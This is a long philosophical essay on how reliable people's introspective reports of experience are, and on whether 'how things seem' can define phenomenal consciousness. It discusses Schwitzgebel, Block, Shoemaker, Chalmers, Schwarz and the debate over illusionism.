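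Their surprise shows that they had wrongly predicted what they could do, and they could have made that prediction without examining their experience. The more relevant claim is that people hear the walls and furniture around them all the time and fail to notice this even when they try. In support, Schwitzgebel and Gordon mention a musicians' practice room that can simulate the acoustics of a much larger hall. People who walk in tend to glance up, as if to check the height of the ceiling. Echoes clearly influence what they do, but information can guide behaviour without feeling like anything, as it seems to in blindsight. So the experiments show that people are wrong about their abilities, but we need a further argument to show that they are wrong about a phenomenal presentation.

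### Picturing a house

When people describe their mental images, there is no external object to check their reports against. Schwitzgebel asks readers to picture the front of their house, then asks whether they can keep the chimney vivid while they picture the front door, and whether the outer parts of the image have a colour before they think of giving them one. Many people find that they can't say.

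People who describe their mental images differ widely in what they report. When Francis Galton asked people in the late nineteenth century to picture their breakfast table, some described an image as bright as the real scene and others said they had none. Researchers can test such reports by checking whether people who report vivid, detailed images do better at tasks that images should help with, such as rotating a shape in the mind. Schwitzgebel argues that the correlations between these reports and task performance are weak.

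Several things could explain the weak correlation between reported vividness and performance on these tasks. Two people with similar images may differ in how good an image has to be before they call it "vivid", which is the criterion problem again. Images may also be less useful for these tasks than they seem, so people with vivid images may solve the puzzles another way. Or many of the reports may be wrong.

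The philosopher Jakob Hohwy thinks the reports may vary because the images do. Someone who pictures her house to plan repainting it may have a different image from someone who imagines walking up to the door, and the image of someone given no purpose may keep changing. This would explain why people disagree with one another, and even with themselves a minute later. It explains less clearly why someone with a changing image should be unable to say whether the chimney has a colour now.

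### Schwitzgebel's general case and two replies

Schwitzgebel makes his general argument in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, a chapter of his 2011 book *Perplexities of Consciousness*. He thinks that ordinary people reflecting calmly make large mistakes about basic features of their current experience, though he grants that it is hard to go badly wrong about a severe pain, or about the colour of a bright red object straight ahead. Most philosophers now accept that people can be wrong about their experience, but they usually have in mind small details, brief lapses or strange medical conditions.

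In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He sincerely looks for anger in himself and finds none, but he says she is usually right in such situations. He questions whether every such case must be one where he was angry without feeling it, or felt the anger but gave it the wrong name.

People also tend to be convinced that much of their visual field looks sharp at once, a conviction the playing card test upset. Schwitzgebel suspects that people looking at a desk check whether each object, such as a stapler or a pen, is clear by looking straight at it, and then conclude that all of them were clear all along. When he asks them to let their eyes move around while they think about the areas they aren't looking at, most come to say that only a tiny, shifting area is clear. Those who change their minds must have been badly wrong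 either before or after.

The argument from disagreement also works when nobody changes their mind. At a 2002 summer seminar in Santa Cruz, philosophers spent a week on whether thinking has a felt character of its own, beyond any images, inner speech and feelings that come with it. In a poll at the end of the week, 17 said that it does and 8 that it doesn't. Unless their minds differed enormously, some of them were wrong about something they do constantly. Some of the disagreement may have been about what "thinking" or "felt character" means, although Schwitzgebel doesn't believe the participants saw it that way.

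He also uses illusions weaker than the two lines to test the claim that nobody can be wrong about how things look. Someone looks at a cross with equal arms and hears that the upright one may look slightly longer. She may hesitate, change her mind, or report an illusion she isn't having because she expects one. The two lines make reports of appearance seem safe from error partly because their effect is so strong.

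The philosopher Tim Bayne objects that Schwitzgebel has generalised from hard cases. Schwitzgebel complains that defenders of introspection bias the argument by discussing only pain and bright colours, but discussing only imagery and emotion biases it the other way. We can't draw a conclusion about introspection in general without an account of what makes some cases harder than others.

Bayne holds that matching judgements about the world support some introspective judgements. Someone who judges that she is having an experience of a red tomato is normally also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of her, and other people can check whether there is. He calls these introspective judgements *scaffolded*. Judgements about whether a thought has its own felt character lack this support, and he calls them *freestanding*. If a mismatch between what people say they experience and what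 they can perceive counts against their reports, as it does in the playing card test, a match should count in their favour. He also points out that people in that test correctly say they can't see the card sharply. The test undermines a general belief, formed over years of looking around, and to refute that belief we have to trust people's judgements about what they are experiencing at that moment.

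This is a good reason to trust many laboratory reports more than Schwitzgebel's examples might suggest, but the support is only partial. In the worked example, the volunteer's report of seeing a shape is matched, as it should be, by a readiness to judge that there is a shape, and both shift together when she becomes warier. A woman whose colour experiences are the reverse of other people's will also pass every test with tomatoes. The scaffolding gives some assurance that a report tracks what the subject can perceive, but not that it describes how the experience feels.

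Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, accepts that introspection is unreliable but denies that much follows from this. He distinguishes *brute errors* from *basing errors*. In a brute error, a person properly bases a belief on good evidence, but the belief is false, as when a perfect hallucination convinces her that there is a dagger in front of her. In a basing error, she has good evidence for the truth but fails to base her belief on it. Smithies thinks that perception is open to both kinds of error, but introspection only to basing errors. On his view, an experience itself justifies her in believing that she has it. If she doesn't have the experience, she doesn't have that justification, so introspection can't justify a false belief. On this view, people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but believe that they can see, are failing to respond to the evidence they have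 rather than following misleading inner evidence.

Smithies concludes that a person always has introspective justification for believing that she has an experience if and only if she has it (the *epistemic privilege thesis*), but that she may not manage to form the belief. He rejects the stronger *doxastic privilege thesis*, that she has the experience if and only if she actually has a justified belief that she has it. Clause 2 would need this stronger thesis. Experimenters collect reports of the beliefs people form, not the ones they would be justified in forming. If Smithies is right, a volunteer who pressed the wrong key had the justification she needed to press the right one, but the experimenter's data are still wrong.

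### Nothing to check the reports against

Measuring experience through reports raises the problem of calibration. Researchers can check a scale by putting a known weight on it, but they have no equivalent check for reports, because they can control what is on the screen but not how it looks to the volunteer. Every other sign that she saw something, such as a brain response or a quick reaction, became a sign of experience only because researchers found it together with reports.

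Gamez, in *The Measurement of Consciousness*, responds by making the assumptions explicit. He compares a normal adult human brain with the platinum-iridium bar that once defined the metre. Nobody could check that the bar was a metre long, because a metre was by definition the length of the bar. Gamez proposes that researchers assume such brains are conscious, that people's reports during an experiment vary with their experience, and that people can report every aspect of their experience if asked in the right way. Researchers can still check reports for consistency, and their results are true given the assumptions.

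He doesn't think people can describe a whole experience, because it changes as soon as they start speaking. His solution is to ask about one small thing at a time. A volunteer fixes her eyes on a cross, a picture appears for 200 milliseconds, and she answers a single yes/no question, such as whether there was a red square at the bottom left. The experimenter then shows the picture again and asks a different question, building up a description of that kind of moment.

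This is close to clause 2 and clearer about its status, but the assumptions are strong. The third rules out in advance the experiences beyond report that Block believes in. The second is only that reports and experience are statistically connected, not how closely, so any particular answer could still be wrong. The comparison with the metre also fails in one respect. Before anyone chose the bar as the standard, there was no fact about whether it was a metre long, but a phenomenal realist thinks there is already a fact about how the red square looked to the volunteer.

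Shea treats every sign of experience as open to correction, and deals with this problem by relying on the signs' usual agreement. Someone who says she saw a red cube can normally also press a button for it, plan around it and remember it later. This agreement suggests that the signs have a common cause. Researchers could look for that cause in clear cases, then check whether it is present where reports are missing or doubtful. If the evidence points to a single underlying property, experience and access probably always occur together. If it points to two properties, one of which sometimes occurs without the other, that is some evidence that experience and access can occur separately.

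Agreement between measures of experience isn't hard to find, but it doesn't show that they measure the right thing. *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge* (2023) reports that people's ratings agree with their measured performance for stimuli that a second image quickly masks. *More than words* (2024) tests a method that scores the richness of experience by how far people agree when they freely describe a picture. That agreement came partly from guessing strategies and patterns in language, and the method missed large differences in how rich the experience was.

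The criterion also affects the search for a common cause in the brain, because researchers usually sort trials into "seen" and "unseen" and compare brain activity between them. Suppose, in the worked example, that brain activity on each trial equals the volunteer's internal evidence. With the criterion at 0.5, the stimulus trials she calls "seen" average 1.51 and those she calls "unseen" average −0.14. With the criterion at 1.5, the averages are 2.14 and 0.49. Both rise, although brain activity is the same, because the trials that move from "seen" to "unseen" were the weakest in the first group and become the strongest in the second. Fahrenfort and colleagues found this pattern in real recordings of brain activity. When false alarms were penalized, a computer program could tell more accurately from the recordings whether a square had appeared, but only in the later stages of processing and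 only when the researchers sorted the trials by response. So apparent unconscious processing of "unseen" squares may only reflect volunteers' caution about reporting them. Sandberg and Overgaard reply that most studies ask only whether brain activity differs between clearer and less clear experiences, and that a shift in criterion rarely changes the answer. This defends those studies, but not claims about how much the brain does without experience.

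Another approach is to measure introspection where it can be checked. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) compared people's reports of how they made choices with how they had actually made them. In a task of this sort, someone might choose between flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work, and then say how much each feature mattered to her. Researchers can work out from her choices how much each one did matter. On average, people were far more accurate than chance, and some were much more accurate than others, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) considers whether people miss events in their own minds because they aren't attending to them, as viewers counting basketball passes miss a person in a gorilla suit. It proposes testing whether training in inner attention makes such reports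 more accurate, starting with parts of mental processes that psychologists can already measure with confidence.

These results count against any blanket claim that people are bad at introspection, and they make it sensible to speak of good and bad introspectors. But how much weight someone gives to the rent is a fact about how she chooses, and it needn't feel like anything. Researchers could find the volunteers who report such weights most accurately and trust them more when they describe faint shapes and mental images. That would be reasonable if both kinds of report depend on the same skill, but nobody can test this in the usual way, by comparing the reports about shapes and images with the truth.

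## What the definition does for functional explanation

If phenomenal consciousness is a matter of how things seem, and a psychologist can explain how things come to seem one way or another, the hard problem may be easier than Chalmers thought. The argument has three steps:

1. To be phenomenally conscious is for things to seem some way to you.
2. For things to seem some way to you is for you to be in a certain kind of functional state, one defined by its causes and effects.
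3. So to be phenomenally conscious is to be in that kind of functional state, and whoever explains the state has explained phenomenal consciousness.

The conclusion follows only if "seem" means the same in both premises. The Florentine experimenters, who used "degree of heat" in two senses, could have made a similar mistake. They could have argued that source A has a greater degree of heat than source B because A melts paraffin, that whatever has the greater degree of heat melts more ice, and that A therefore melts more ice. Each premise is true in one sense of the phrase, but the conclusion is false because B melts more ice.

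If "seem" refers to a propositional seeming, such as judging that the lower line is longer, premise 2 is plausible. The judgement has typical causes, such as light from the two lines, and typical effects, such as saying "the lower one" and being surprised when a ruler shows otherwise. Once we have explained these, little seems left to explain. But premise 1 then means that phenomenal consciousness consists in judging, which phenomenal realists deny.

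If "seem" refers to a phenomenal presentation, premise 1 is hard to deny because it is nearly a tautology. Premise 2 is then the claim that felt appearances are functional states, which is what functionalists and realists disagree about. The definition gives no reason to accept premise 2.

A functionalist can answer that the two senses refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. The Florentine argument fails because heat and temperature are different things. If a felt appearance just is a judgement of some kind, the three-step argument is sound. But showing that it is requires a theory of consciousness, which the definition does not supply.

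### Two camps and a headache

People can accept or reject the argument without noticing which sense of "seem" they have in mind. In *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness*, Rafael Harth claims that most people who argue about consciousness belong to one of two camps. Members of Camp #1 want to explain why people believe and say they are conscious, which Chalmers calls the meta-problem. They think nothing is left to explain after tracing the causes through the brain. Members of Camp #2 think there is also the experience itself to explain.

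Harth traces the split to how people treat their own case. Both camps agree that John's claim to have a headache is what needs explaining, and members of Camp #1 apply nearly the same rule to themselves. They regard their own impression of a headache as an output of the brain's model of the world, and that output can be wrong like any other. Members of Camp #2 regard their experience as the evidence on which everything else rests, including scientists' readings from a screen. Harth takes Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* and Chalmers's *The Conscious Mind* (1996) as the standard statements of the two positions. Chalmers writes there that we are surer of conscious experience than of anything else, though he admits that he cannot prove it exists.

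The camps also disagree about borderline cases. If consciousness is a role that some part of the brain plays, such as producing the unified story a person tells about herself, its boundaries will be vague. Harth thinks that if two people disagreed about whether an AI system with a similar architecture was conscious, Camp #1 should say that neither was right, just as no exact number of pebbles makes a heap. Camp #2 holds that there is always an answer, even if no one can find it.

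In the comments under the essay, two readers argued about a headache that someone is having now, which rules out faulty memory as the source of a mistake. One sided with Camp #1 and said that a mechanical account of how the brain produces the thought "I have a headache" would be completely satisfying. This reader could imagine altering a brain, perhaps with magnetic stimulation, so that it reliably produced "I don't have a headache" in a person who met some objective definition of having one. The other reader thought that nobody could be wrong about a present headache, and that a doctor who says "You may be sure you have a terrible headache, but maybe you don't" is talking nonsense.

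The Camp #1 reader then agreed that nobody can be mistaken about a current experience, but only because, on this view, experiences are not about anything and so cannot be false. A person on Earth can have a true or false belief about the centre of Jupiter but cannot have an experience about it. The critic wanted the stronger claim that the person's *belief* about the headache cannot be false. Both readers could therefore accept the sentence "you can't be wrong about how things seem to you" and still disagree.

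The critic's best objection was that beliefs are as subjective as pains, and that nobody knows what it would mean for neurons to cause a belief. An utterance is a movement of the mouth, and explaining it differs from explaining a reflex only in the number of neurons involved. But the Camp #1 reader wanted to explain the belief as well as the words. If the critic is right, premise 2 is doubtful even when "seem" means "judge".

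The Camp #1 reader answered with the example of an aircraft whose rudder swings hard to one side. An investigator disconnects the autopilot from the rudder, flies the aircraft again, and finds conditions in which the autopilot forms a wrong model of what the aircraft is doing. The investigator now has to explain an internal representation instead of a movement, but this raises no new kind of mystery. That is a good answer if a belief is like the autopilot's model, a state that gets its content from what causes it and what it controls. The critic thought a belief involved more than that, and the example does not rule this out.

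### Thoughts about one's own mind

One way to join the two senses of "seem" is to treat a felt appearance as a judgement about one's own mind. David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory is the best-known version. Berger's *How Things Seem to Higher-Order Thought Theorists* defends it from the ordinary observation that a mental state is not conscious if the person is in no way aware of being in it. Rosenthal proposes that this awareness comes from a thought, so a state is conscious just when the person has a suitable thought that she is in it. Consciousness is then a matter of which mental states it seems to her that she is in.

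Berger works out which thoughts can make a mental state conscious by ruling out those that cannot. The thought has to assert that you yourself are in the state now. Hoping that a friend will be happy tomorrow does not make anyone's happiness conscious, nor does thinking about what the friend is feeling now, and imagining that you are in pain does not make you feel pain. The thought also must not seem to you to rest on inference or observation, because a therapist can persuade you that you are angry without making you feel the anger. The thought itself is usually not conscious. If it had to be, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end.

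This theory would require changing clause 1 to say that it seems to the subject that she is in some mental state. In masked priming experiments, participants who deny seeing a square, and can't guess above chance what was shown, are still quicker to identify a square afterwards. Berger says it seemed to them, nonconsciously, that there was a square, and thinks things can seem some way even to someone asleep or under anaesthetic. If so, things can seem some way to a subject who is not phenomenally conscious.

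Jesse Mulder objected that merely representing a state does not make anything seem any way to anybody. Berger agrees that this is true of many representations, such as states of the retina that carry information about edges. He thinks higher-order thoughts are different because they assert something. The thought that your computer is in front of you makes it seem to be there, and the thought that you are seeing a square makes it seem that you are seeing one.

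Mulder also imagines that the therapist persuades a man that he is angry, and a neuroscientist then erases every trace of how he came to think so. His thought now seems to have no basis. Berger accepts that the man would be consciously angry, and suspects that anyone who doubts it has not fully imagined removing the traces. But it is odd that deleting a memory would be enough to make someone feel angry.

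A thought can also occur without the state it is about. Suppose a woman's brain misfires and produces the thought that she is in pain, with all the features the theory requires, when she is in no state of pain. On Rosenthal's theory she is still consciously in pain, and he suggests calling the pain "merely notional". Berger counts this as an advantage because it allows a person's mind to differ from how it appears to her. Many critics find this result incoherent. If the thought alone is enough for the whole experience, the hurting has to come from a thought, and most thoughts do not hurt. A realist will say that the woman thinks she is in pain but isn't.

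Rosenthal's theory also implies something different about the man who mistakes ice for a hot poker. If he has an apparently direct thought that he is feeling heat, he consciously feels heat, whatever sensory state the ice has caused. His report would then be right about how things consciously seem to him and wrong only about the underlying sensory state. Clause 2 therefore fits this theory well.

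But the argument for the theory has a gap. The ordinary observation is that a state is conscious *only if* the person is aware of being in it. The theory also requires that a state is conscious *if* she is suitably aware of it. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as having to enter a race to win it doesn't mean that everyone who enters wins. Berger slides from the first to the second when he says that, by the ordinary principle, suitably seeming to be in a state is "all there is" to its being conscious. He rightly complains that critics who insist on a further felt property beg the question, but a theorist who assumes that there is no such property also begs it.

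In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal gives a separate reason to distrust the further property. He argues that if consciousness were built into mental qualities, what a person learned about them through consciousness would overrule every other source, and nobody could describe them informatively. Calling a quality "what seeing a ripe tomato produces" would not help, since the quality might vary undetectably from one person to the next. He notes that many defenders of the view, including Block, accept this consequence. This is a problem for the realist, who has to use a term he can't explain to people who don't already understand it. But the difficulty of describing the property doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

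Shani (2014), in *Knowing How it Feels*, rejects the general strategy of reducing sentience (feeling) to sapience (knowing), while agreeing that the two are deeply connected. Proponents of this strategy start with states that would not be conscious on their own and try to make them conscious by adding the right representational relations between them.

### Appearance as content

Representationalists also try to connect the two senses of "seem", but without appealing to thoughts about one's own mind. They hold that a felt appearance is a kind of representational content. The lower line looks longer to the viewer because her visual experience represents it as longer, and there is nothing more to how it looks. This also applies to a viewer who has measured the lines, since her experience can represent something she doesn't believe. The view would also support premise 2 on the reading where it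 most needs support, if someone can explain in functional terms what it is for a brain state to represent a length.

Content alone cannot be enough, though. The masked square's effect on what participants do next suggests that their brains represented it, yet they report no appearance of a square. A representationalist therefore needs a further condition, and the obvious one is that the content be access conscious in Block's sense. The realist will then ask again why accessible content should feel like anything.

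The woman whose experiences of red and green are the reverse of her neighbours' poses another difficulty for representationalists. When she looks at a tomato, the same kind of surface causes her experience as causes theirs, and her experience also leads her to say "red". On most functional accounts of representation, her experience therefore has the same content as theirs, so the difference in how the experiences feel is not a difference in content. Representationalists can reply that such a woman is impossible, or that either she or her neighbours misrepresent tomatoes, though it would be hard to say which.

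Other philosophers hold instead that content depends on consciousness. John Searle thinks that only a conscious being can have thoughts about anything. As Block reports, Searle argues that a machine with the same computational organisation as a person need not think or feel, because running a program does not duplicate the causal powers of a brain. If Searle is right, a machine that prints "the lower line is longer" has not judged anything, and premise 2 is false on both readings. The critic in the headache exchange defended a similar position.

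Searle says it is an empirical question whether a system made of, say, water pipes has the right powers. Block, who agrees with much of Searle's position, replies that nobody has any idea how to test it. He imagines that Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, shares all the causal relations between perceptions, thoughts and actions that common sense recognises in us, but has a quite different physical make-up. The similarity is some reason to think that Data is conscious, but Block thinks a discovery could cancel that reason without casting doubt on the similarity. If an android's supposed pain turned out to be the kind of process that in humans only regulates the pituitary gland, we should be less confident that it hurt. Without such a discovery, Block says, we cannot even conceive of evidence that would justify a firm belief either way. Someone who accepted the three-step argument,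 with "seem" meaning "judge", could settle the matter by checking whether Data makes judgements.

### Pain with the feeling missing

A functionalist can argue that a felt appearance and a judgement could never occur without each other, instead of claiming that they are the same thing. The opposing claim is that absent qualia are possible, meaning that a state could have all the causes and effects of a pain without feeling like anything. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers notes that people usually support this claim by describing an outlandish system that shares our functional organisation, such as the population of China arranged to work like a brain.

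Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, argues that absent qualia are impossible. Pains tend to make people believe that they feel a certain way, as well as making them wince and seek help, so anything functionally identical to pain would produce that belief too. If a man had such a state without the feeling, his behaviour and introspection would both indicate pain, and nothing could count as evidence against it. A brain scan might show that he differs from the rest of us, but Shoemaker asks what entitles us to say that ours is the genuine pain, given that the same kinds of behavioural and introspective evidence support his claim to be in pain.

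Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. If absent qualia are possible, how a pain feels is entirely independent of its causal powers.
2. If a feature of a mental state is entirely independent of the state's causal powers, nobody can know about that feature.
3. People can know how their pains feel.
4. So absent qualia are not possible.

Step 2 rests on the idea that we can know about something only if it affects us in some way. Shoemaker denies that he relies on the much stronger principle that a claim nobody could verify is meaningless. He also allows that people's experiences of colour could differ undetectably, as in the woman with red and green reversed. So even if his argument works, functional organisation guarantees that a subject feels something but does not determine exactly what.

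Block accepts steps 2 and 3 on any reasonable reading, but rejects step 1. He imagines a body that looks like yours from outside but has a little man in its head. The man has a blackboard showing the number of the body's current state, a bank of lights showing what its senses are receiving, and an enormous table. He looks up the number and the pattern of lights in the table, presses the buttons listed there to move the body, and writes the next number on the blackboard. The body does whatever you would do. When a headache would make you call for aspirin, the body calls for it too. The little man need not have a headache, and Block asks why we should think that the whole system has one.

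Perhaps a functional duplicate of you would feel no pain and have only what Block calls "ersatz pain". Even so, how your pain feels could still affect what it does. Block compares a hydraulic computer with an electrical one that performs the same functions. The electrical computer works without fluid, but the hydraulic one still depends on its fluid.

Block says that step 1 is ambiguous and that the argument depends on the ambiguity. "Independent of its causal powers" might mean that your pain could lose its feeling and still have the same effects. The feeling would then make no causal difference, and step 2 would apply. Or it might mean that some other state with the same causes and effects lacks the feeling. The possibility of ersatz pain shows only this second kind of independence, which doesn't threaten your knowledge of your own pain. It does threaten functionalism, because if the little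 man's system can be in the functional state without being in pain, then pain is not that functional state.

The reply is convincing about what feelings do, but Shoemaker can still ask how you know your own pain isn't ersatz, since a system with ersatz pain would have the same beliefs about itself. Block could say that you know because in your case the feeling produces the belief. In the same way, someone looking at real rain can know it is raining, even though a good enough screen would have fooled him. On this view, your knowledge of your pain is ordinary and fallible. A realist who wants more certainty, as members of Camp #2 usually do, has to find something in the belief itself that the ersatz case lacks.

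Block did not claim to have shown that absent qualia are possible. He warned that intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate, and that the little man's system seems to lack thoughts as much as feelings. Anyone persuaded by the example should therefore doubt premise 2 on both readings, as Searle does. Shoemaker replied in *Absent Qualia are Impossible*, where he took the dispute to be about what anyone can sensibly say about felt qualities.

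Realists also have to be careful how they use "appear". *On Leaving Out What It's Like* sets out Kripke's point that the usual distinction between how things appear and how they are does not apply to conscious states, and then turns to absent qualia. A realist may want to accept both Kripke's point and the possibility of absent qualia. But ersatz pain leads to the judgement that one is in pain, so if "appear" meant "be judged", ersatz pain would appear to be pain and, by Kripke's point, would be pain. The two claims are consistent only if "appear" refers to how a state feels.

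### What a zombie would say

Zombies raise the same difficulty for a whole person. A woman's zombie twin says "I am conscious" whenever she does and defends the claim with the same arguments, since their brains work alike. If judging is a matter of function, the twin also makes the same judgements. A complete physical explanation of the twin's words would also fully explain hers without mentioning feelings. Chalmers, who thinks that zombies are conceivable and that consciousness is not physical, calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgement.

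Tomasik (2014), in *What Knowledge of Consciousness Says about Theories of Consciousness*, asks how anyone knows that they are conscious. He thinks a theory has to explain both how neurons come to encode the belief "I am conscious" and why a feeling goes with it. Functionalists explain both with one process. Epiphenomenalists believe that the brain causes feelings but that feelings have no physical effects, so they can't say that the feeling caused the brain's belief.

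Chalmers answers, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, that in a direct phenomenal belief the experience is part of the belief, so there is "no causal distance" between them. The twin would then say the same words without having quite the same belief. But this answer applies only to the belief, not to the report. Chalmers himself says that, for the epiphenomenalist, the match between consciousness and reports looks like "something of a lucky coincidence". That would be a serious problem for clause 2, because a woman would have reported being in pain even if she had felt nothing.

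Tomasik imagines an opponent who replies that "I" refers to a body together with its feelings, and that this combination, unlike the zombie, does know that it is conscious. He answers that only the body acts, so the feelings would still make no difference to what the person says or does. Natural selection also could not have given us a true belief in such feelings. Animals that reason by valid rules survive better because the rules are valid, but a feeling without effects could not have helped any animal survive. Tomasik concludes that functionalism is the simplest view, though he admits that preferring simplicity on questions nobody can test is something of a leap of faith.

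Tomasik's argument is strong against epiphenomenalism but weaker against realists who think that feelings are brain states with effects. He regards their view as disguised dualism because they say that the concept of consciousness differs from any functional concept. Block answers that two concepts can pick out one thing. You can think of a cramp as a sudden involuntary muscle contraction, or attend to how it feels and think "this thing in my leg", and both thoughts are about the same cramp. A neurological concept and a concept based on attention might likewise pick out a single brain state. Block concedes that we have no idea how a feeling and a pattern of brain activity could be the same property, but this concession doesn't make him a dualist.

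The zombie is a test of premise 1 of the three-step argument. If "seem" means "judge", things seem some way to the zombie, so by premise 1 it is phenomenally conscious, which contradicts its description. Anyone who uses "seem" this way must therefore give up either premise 1 or the idea that the description makes sense. In the survey of philosophers that Tomasik cites, 16.0% found zombies inconceivable and 23.3% thought them possible.

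One can also consistently think that zombies are conceivable but impossible. Someone who holds this view can reject the three-step argument and still accept its conclusion. Block distinguishes two groups of functionalists. The first derives its view from the meaning of mental words, and the second expects psychology to discover that consciousness is a certain functional property. He counts the second group as phenomenal realists. Their theory might be true, but they would have to support it with experiments, as chemists had to do for the claim that water is H2O.

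### Why seemings look certain

Whatever one thinks of zombies, there ought to be a functional explanation of why people *judge* that they can't be wrong about how things seem, since the judgement affects what they say. *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) offers one, starting with how to build a robot that searches for mushrooms or landmines, with a light sensor and a database of probabilities about its surroundings. Each signal has many possible causes. A red cube in white light can produce the same signal as a white cube in red light, so the signal should not make the robot certain of anything about the cube. How far it should shift each probability also depends on what is already in the database.

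Schwarz's solution, which is close to standard practice in artificial intelligence, is to add an item to the database for each possible signal. When a signal arrives, the probability of its item goes to 1. The robot then changes every other probability to the one it previously assigned on the assumption that the item was true.

Suppose the robot looks at a tablecloth in a dim room, and its database gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each. The signal it receives has a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. The overall probability of the signal is (1/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/8) + (1/3 × 1/8) = 1/6. The green term is 1/12, which is half of 1/6, so the signal raises the probability of green to 1/2 and lowers red and blue to 1/4 each.

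When the robot looks again from the same place, its database already gives the same signal a high probability, so the signal barely changes anything, as it should. If the designers had left out the extra items and made every such look double the odds of green, the probability of green would rise to 2/3 after the second look and 4/5 after the third, although the robot had learned nothing new.

Schwarz calls the extra items "imaginary propositions", by analogy with imaginary numbers. They need not describe the electrical signals, and bare labels such as "A" and "B" would also work. They do not distinguish one way the world could be from another, so nothing about the world could make them false.

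Suppose that human brains work roughly like this and that the world is entirely physical. People would still be certain about something in each experience, even while doubting everything they would normally conclude from it about the world. In Schwarz's example, someone reading a paper can completely rule out that she is having an ordinary day's skiing. She can do this because the label that goes with skiing is incompatible with the label she has now, not because she knows her brain state. Mary could know every physical fact about colour and still be unable to work out which label a red thing would produce in her, so she would seem to learn a new kind of fact when she first saw one.

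This is a functional account of why seemings look incorrigible, but it makes the label certain, not the report. Schwarz suggests that, to save time, the senses first settle on a single guess about the world. With the two lines, they guess that one is longer, and the guess persists because the process that makes it has no access to what the viewer knows. The viewer does not become certain that the lines differ. When she says "the lower one looks longer", her words can be wrong in all the usual ways. As with Chalmers's direct beliefs, she can hardly express the part that is safe from error.

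The model also does not explain why any of this processing should feel like something. Schwarz says that it involves no direct claims about consciousness, and a zombie's brain would use the same labels. The model explains a propositional seeming, the strong impression that experience reveals special facts. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, Schwarz (2019) goes further, concluding that there are no such facts and that the impression is a by-product of how brains handle sensory signals.

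Schwarz does not conclude that nobody feels pain. He imagines people whose brains work as he describes, and who have learned to say a certain sentence whenever burnt fingers produce the matching label. When one of them, Bob, burns his fingers and says the sentence, he is following the rules of his language, so Schwarz would call what Bob says true. In a stricter sense, it is neither true nor false, because it doesn't represent the world as being any particular way. Schwarz thinks "I am feeling pain" works in roughly this way. In a blog post about the paper, he compares his view with the view that moral statements don't describe facts, and adds that someone who gave all imaginary propositions a probability of zero could no longer learn from her senses.

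A reader who liked Schwarz's explanation replied to the post that it leaves other conclusions open. "There is a chair here" is true because of how some matter is arranged, even though the sentence isn't about particles, and a functionalist could say the same of "I am in pain". A realist could instead say that there are phenomenal facts, and that Schwarz has explained how people come to know and talk about them. Feelings would then need to have some part in that process, and Block's hydraulic computer suggests how they could. A robot can keep track of its signals with bare labels, but in a human brain the felt quality of red might serve as the label.

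## Using the definition against those who deny phenomenal consciousness

The three-step argument used the definition to make phenomenal consciousness easier to explain. Realists more often use the same definition against illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. They argue from the definition that nobody can coherently deny phenomenal consciousness.

Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness to an apparent power to move objects by thought alone. A scientist could accept the power and revise physics, accept it and look for a known force behind it, such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Illusionists take the third approach to phenomenal consciousness. On Frankish's account, when you have a headache, your brain is in a complicated physical state, which introspection captures only partly and represents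 as having a simple felt quality. He calls the physical properties that set off this representation *quasi-phenomenal*. He accepts that people have headaches but denies that headaches have the kind of feel that philosophers call phenomenal.

### The charge of self-refutation

The argument against illusionism runs as follows:

1. If illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness does not exist but seems to exist.
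2. If it seems to exist, things seem some way to somebody.
3. Anyone to whom things seem some way is phenomenally conscious.
4. So if illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness exists, and illusionism is false.

Step 3 is clause 1 of the definition. The argument does not rely on clause 2, so evidence that people are bad at reporting how things seem does not undermine it.

The everyday version of the argument often uses an example like the smell of coffee. You may think you smell coffee when there is none in the house, but people say it can't "only seem" to you that you are having that experience, because its seeming that way *is* the experience. *Could Consciousness be an Illusion?* (2014), a blog post, makes the same point about a throbbing knee, then objects that we are sometimes wrong about our own experience, since hypochondriacs can persuade themselves that they feel nausea. This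 objection does little harm to the argument, because a hypochondriac who is wrong about the nausea presumably still feels something, which is all that step 3 requires.

John Searle gave a version of the argument in the New York Review of Books, replying to a letter from Dennett about a 1995 review. Searle had asked readers to pinch their left forearms and notice the small pain, and he accused Dennett of denying the very data that a theory of consciousness has to explain. He agreed that common sense makes mistakes about pain, such as placing it in the arm itself, which he thought neurobiology had refuted. But such a correction needs a difference between how things seem and how they are, and Searle held that there is no such difference when the question is whether conscious states exist: "If it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am conscious."

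The word "consciously" makes this sentence almost impossible to deny but useless against an illusionist, who denies that anything consciously seems any way to us in Searle's sense. In a 1997 version, which Frankish quotes, Searle left the word out and said that if it seems to him exactly as if he is having conscious experiences, then he is. This version applies to what illusionists say, but they can reject it without contradicting themselves.

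*The Consciousness Deniers*, a 2018 essay by Galen Strawson, calls the denial of consciousness the silliest claim ever made, because an illusion of consciousness would itself be an instance of consciousness. If a hypnotist makes you feel intense pain, someone might call the pain illusory because nothing has damaged your body, but you are still in pain. An illusionist can agree, because his argument doesn't rely on the missing damage and he has a different account of what being in pain consists in.

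Strawson admits that his argument begs the question, but he thinks begging the question is sometimes the correct response. He compares philosophical behaviourism, on which consciousness is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave, with the theory that consciousness is really just pizza. The pizza theory allows that consciousness exists, because pizza exists, yet everyone knows from experience that consciousness isn't pizza. The comparison would be unfair to functionalists, whom Strawson also counts as deniers, because the states they identify with consciousness explain behaviour and pizza doesn't. For example, a state that registers damage and controls the muscles of the face explains a wince.

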